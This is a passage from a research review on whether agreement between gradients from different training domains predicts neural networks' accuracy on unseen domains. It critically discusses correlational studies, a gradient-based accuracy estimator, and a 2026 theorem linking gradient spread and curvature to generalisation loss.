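Ballas and Diou, who search for gradient agreement early in training, found a similar pattern on VLCS. Under ordinary training, the domains' gradients began to disagree as the loss fell. They interpret this as convergence to minima that generalise poorly, but batch noise or gradients that cancel at a pooled minimum would produce the same curve. The shrinking gaps between domains under Fishr on Colored MNIST and the masked-gradient correlations on the spirals also show what a method does to gradients, but do not compare alignment with accuracy across many networks.

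### Predicting the accuracy of 12,000 networks

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) ran the largest correlational study, *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They used only ordinary training and asked why some of the resulting networks do much better on an unseen domain than others with the same accuracy on the training domains.

They trained about 12,000 networks on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and PACS. For each choice of training domains, they drew 100 random combinations of settings such as learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and trained each network for 5,000 steps. They split each unseen domain in half and computed the candidate measures on one half and accuracy on the other. They calculated rank correlations separately for each combination of training and test domains, then averaged them.

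Two of their measures use gradients. *Fisher Align* compares the Fisher information matrix on the training data with the one on unlabelled images from the unseen domain. The leading eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions in weight space in which a small step changes the network's outputs most. Vedantam and colleagues expected networks to generalise better if these directions were similar for both sets of images. The *Jacobian norm* measures how much the outputs change when the input pixels change slightly, so it uses derivatives with respect to the image instead of the weights.

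The table shows each measure's rank correlation with performance on the unseen domain, with signs set so that a higher value always means better prediction. For the last two columns, Vedantam and colleagues combined each measure with training-domain accuracy in a linear regression, using either the same coefficients for all combinations of domains or separate ones for each.

| Measure | Alone | Combined, same coefficients | Combined, separate coefficients |
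|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain accuracy | 0.712 | – | – |
| Fisher Align | 0.441 | 0.092 | 0.727 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.834 |
| Sharpness of the loss | 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| Entropy of predictions on the unseen domain | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |

Fisher Align predicts accuracy on unseen domains, but much less well than training-domain accuracy does. Adding it to training-domain accuracy barely improves the prediction, raising the correlation by only 0.015 when the coefficients are separate. Changes of around 0.01 may come from the fitting itself, because adding the entropy of predictions on the training domains lowered the correlation to 0.705, and an added measure should never make such a fit worse. With the same coefficients everywhere, adding Fisher Align makes the prediction much worse, probably because its typical values differ between networks and datasets. Fisher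 Align's correlation also varies by dataset, from 0.585 on Rotated MNIST to 0.368 on VLCS and 0.212 on PACS.

The Jacobian norm appears to add more, but its correlation was 0.83 on the rotated digits and about zero on PACS and VLCS. Sharpness, which measures how much small changes to the weights can raise the loss, was a poor predictor on all the datasets that mattered. However, it measures how large the curvature is, not whether the domains have similar curvature.

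These figures may be slightly flattering, because Vedantam and colleagues tested several variants of each measure and reported the one with the highest correlation.

The results from Vedantam and colleagues do not settle whether agreement between training domains predicts accuracy on unseen domains, because they pooled all the training domains before computing any measure. Fisher Align compares this pool with the unseen domain, which the AND-mask, Fish and Fishr never have access to, so its weak performance is discouraging for those methods. But it doesn't set an upper limit on what they could achieve, because it doesn't measure agreement between training domains. The Fisher matrix also does not depend on the labels, so Fisher Align shares a weakness with exact Hessian matching on Colored MNIST, where the shortcut can be detected only through its relation to the label. None of the three datasets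 in the study reverses the correlation between a shortcut and the label, as Colored MNIST does.

The evidence is also limited to networks trained in the ordinary way. Methods that encourage gradient agreement could produce far higher alignment than any of these networks had.

### A comparison of 48 networks

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) included other training methods in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*. Their 48 networks cover every combination of four architectures, three kinds of regularisation and four training methods (ordinary training, IRM, CORAL and DANN). The table gives the rank correlation between some of their predictors and accuracy on the unseen domain.

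| Predictor | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain accuracy | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Gradient noise | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Fisher comparison with the unseen domain | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Gradient noise measures only how much gradients vary overall on the training data, while Fishr compares that variation between domains.

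The last row is their own method, which scores a network by its *circuits*. A circuit is the part of the network that produces its predictions for a given class. The score is high if circuits for the same class are similar across training domains and circuits for different classes are not. The method therefore tests whether agreement between training domains predicts generalisation, but it uses circuits instead of gradients. On PACS, the most accurate network was in the top five when ranked by this score, and in the top seven when ranked by training-domain accuracy.

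The results need independent confirmation. Several of Banerjee and colleagues' PACS figures, including 0.73 for training-domain accuracy and 0.21 for the Fisher comparison, equal those of Vedantam and colleagues to two decimals. Different networks would be unlikely to produce these matches, so the table may not be an independent replication. Banerjee and colleagues found that IRM gave the most accurate networks and ordinary training the least accurate. However, in the DomainBed results that Shi and colleagues report for PACS, ordinary training scores 85.7% and IRM 84.4%.

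### Gradients on unlabelled images from the new domain

Gradients can also help estimate how accurate a trained network will be on a new domain. *Leveraging Gradient Information for Out-of-Domain Performance Estimations* (Khramtsova, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this with unlabelled images from the new domain.

Without labels, one cannot compute the usual loss. They therefore use the entropy of the network's predictions, which is low when the network is confident. Their reasoning is that a network far from suited to the new images would have to change its weights a good deal to become confident about them. They approximate this change with the same kind of expansion that Shi and colleagues used for Fish, which leads to two quantities, the norm of the gradient and the norm of the Hessian. Both need only the last layer and no further training. The method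 has four steps:

1. Take held-out images from the training data and make many altered sets, for example by changing colours, brightness or contrast.
2. For each set, record the network's accuracy and the gradient norm g and Hessian norm h of the entropy loss.
3. Fit a linear rule, accuracy = w₀ + w₁ · h + w₂ · g.
4. Compute g and h on the unlabelled images from the new domain and apply the rule.

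The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.2 percentage points on three WILDS datasets, 2.9 on PACS and 6.8 on DomainNet. The best rival methods were off by 5.0 on WILDS and 9.7 on DomainNet. Khramtsova and colleagues claim the lowest average error on all the datasets with several training domains, but on PACS a simple entropy threshold was off by only 2.2 points, though by 7.5 with a different threshold. Errors also matter more where accuracy is low. On DomainNet's quick drawings, the estimate was 9.1 points off when the true accuracy was only 12.6%.

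This is useful evidence that gradients carry information about performance under a shift, but the method measures the size of the gradient on the new domain, not the agreement between gradients from different training domains. It also needs images from the new domain. In these experiments it estimated how well one network performs on several datasets, whereas an alignment measure would have to rank several networks on the same dataset.

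Estimating accuracy from the norms of the entropy gradient and Hessian can fail completely when the new domain changes the relation between a feature and the label. In the two-weight problem, a model that uses only colour is 90% accurate in the first training domain and 10% accurate in the test domain. Shape and colour point to the same label in 70% of examples in the first domain and 30% in the test domain. This difference reverses the sign of one entry in the entropy gradient but leaves its size unchanged, so the gradient norm is the same in both domains, as is the Hessian norm. Any rule based on these two norms would therefore give the same accuracy estimate for both domains. Khramtsova and colleagues acknowledge that their altered images change the inputs but not the relation between inputs and labels.

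### The missing test

A theorem from 2026 suggests which measure of disagreement to test. Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, assume that the K training domains are random draws from a larger population of domains. Training on only these K leads to weights that differ from the best weights for the whole population. To a first approximation, the expected increase in the average loss is

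(1/2K) · tr(H̄⁻¹ Σ_g),

where H̄ is the average Hessian and Σ_g the covariance of the domain gradients, both at the population's best weights. A second term, which depends on the curvature alone, covers random disturbances of the weights.

In the earlier model with one weight and losses of ½(w − 1)², ½(w − 2)² and ½(w − 6)², the curvature is 1 and the three minima have a sample variance of 7. If minima across the whole population of domains have the same variance, training on three domains adds an expected 7/6, or about 1.17, to the average loss on new domains, and training on six adds about 0.58.

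In this formula, the added loss depends on how far apart the domain gradients are relative to the curvature, not on the angle between them. The same disagreement adds more loss in a flat direction, because the weights move further before the gradients balance. The formula applies only if unseen domains resemble the training domains as random draws from the same population would, which rules out a test domain with reversed colours. It gives only the loss added by having few training domains, not the loss that the best weights for the population would still have.

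Ballas and Diou used gradient alignment to motivate SAGE, a training method that adds random noise to each update, but did not test whether alignment predicts accuracy across networks. The noise grows as the average cosine between the domain gradients falls. On OfficeHome, removing this noise lowered accuracy from 87.1% to 86.8%, while removing either of two components aimed at curvature lowered it to 86.6% or 86.3%. The paper gives no spreads for these figures. Showing that the domain gradients contribute anything would require a comparison with constant noise.

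A direct test could reuse the design of Vedantam and colleagues. It would need networks trained with several methods, including Fish and Fishr, and data with both kinds of shift. For each network, one would measure the spread of the domain gradients relative to the curvature on held-out training-domain data, using independent batches to correct for noise. The partial correlation between this measure and accuracy on the unseen domain, controlling for training-domain accuracy, would show whether agreement between domains adds any information. The test should include training domains as similar as the two in Colored MNIST, since such domains agree on the shortcut.
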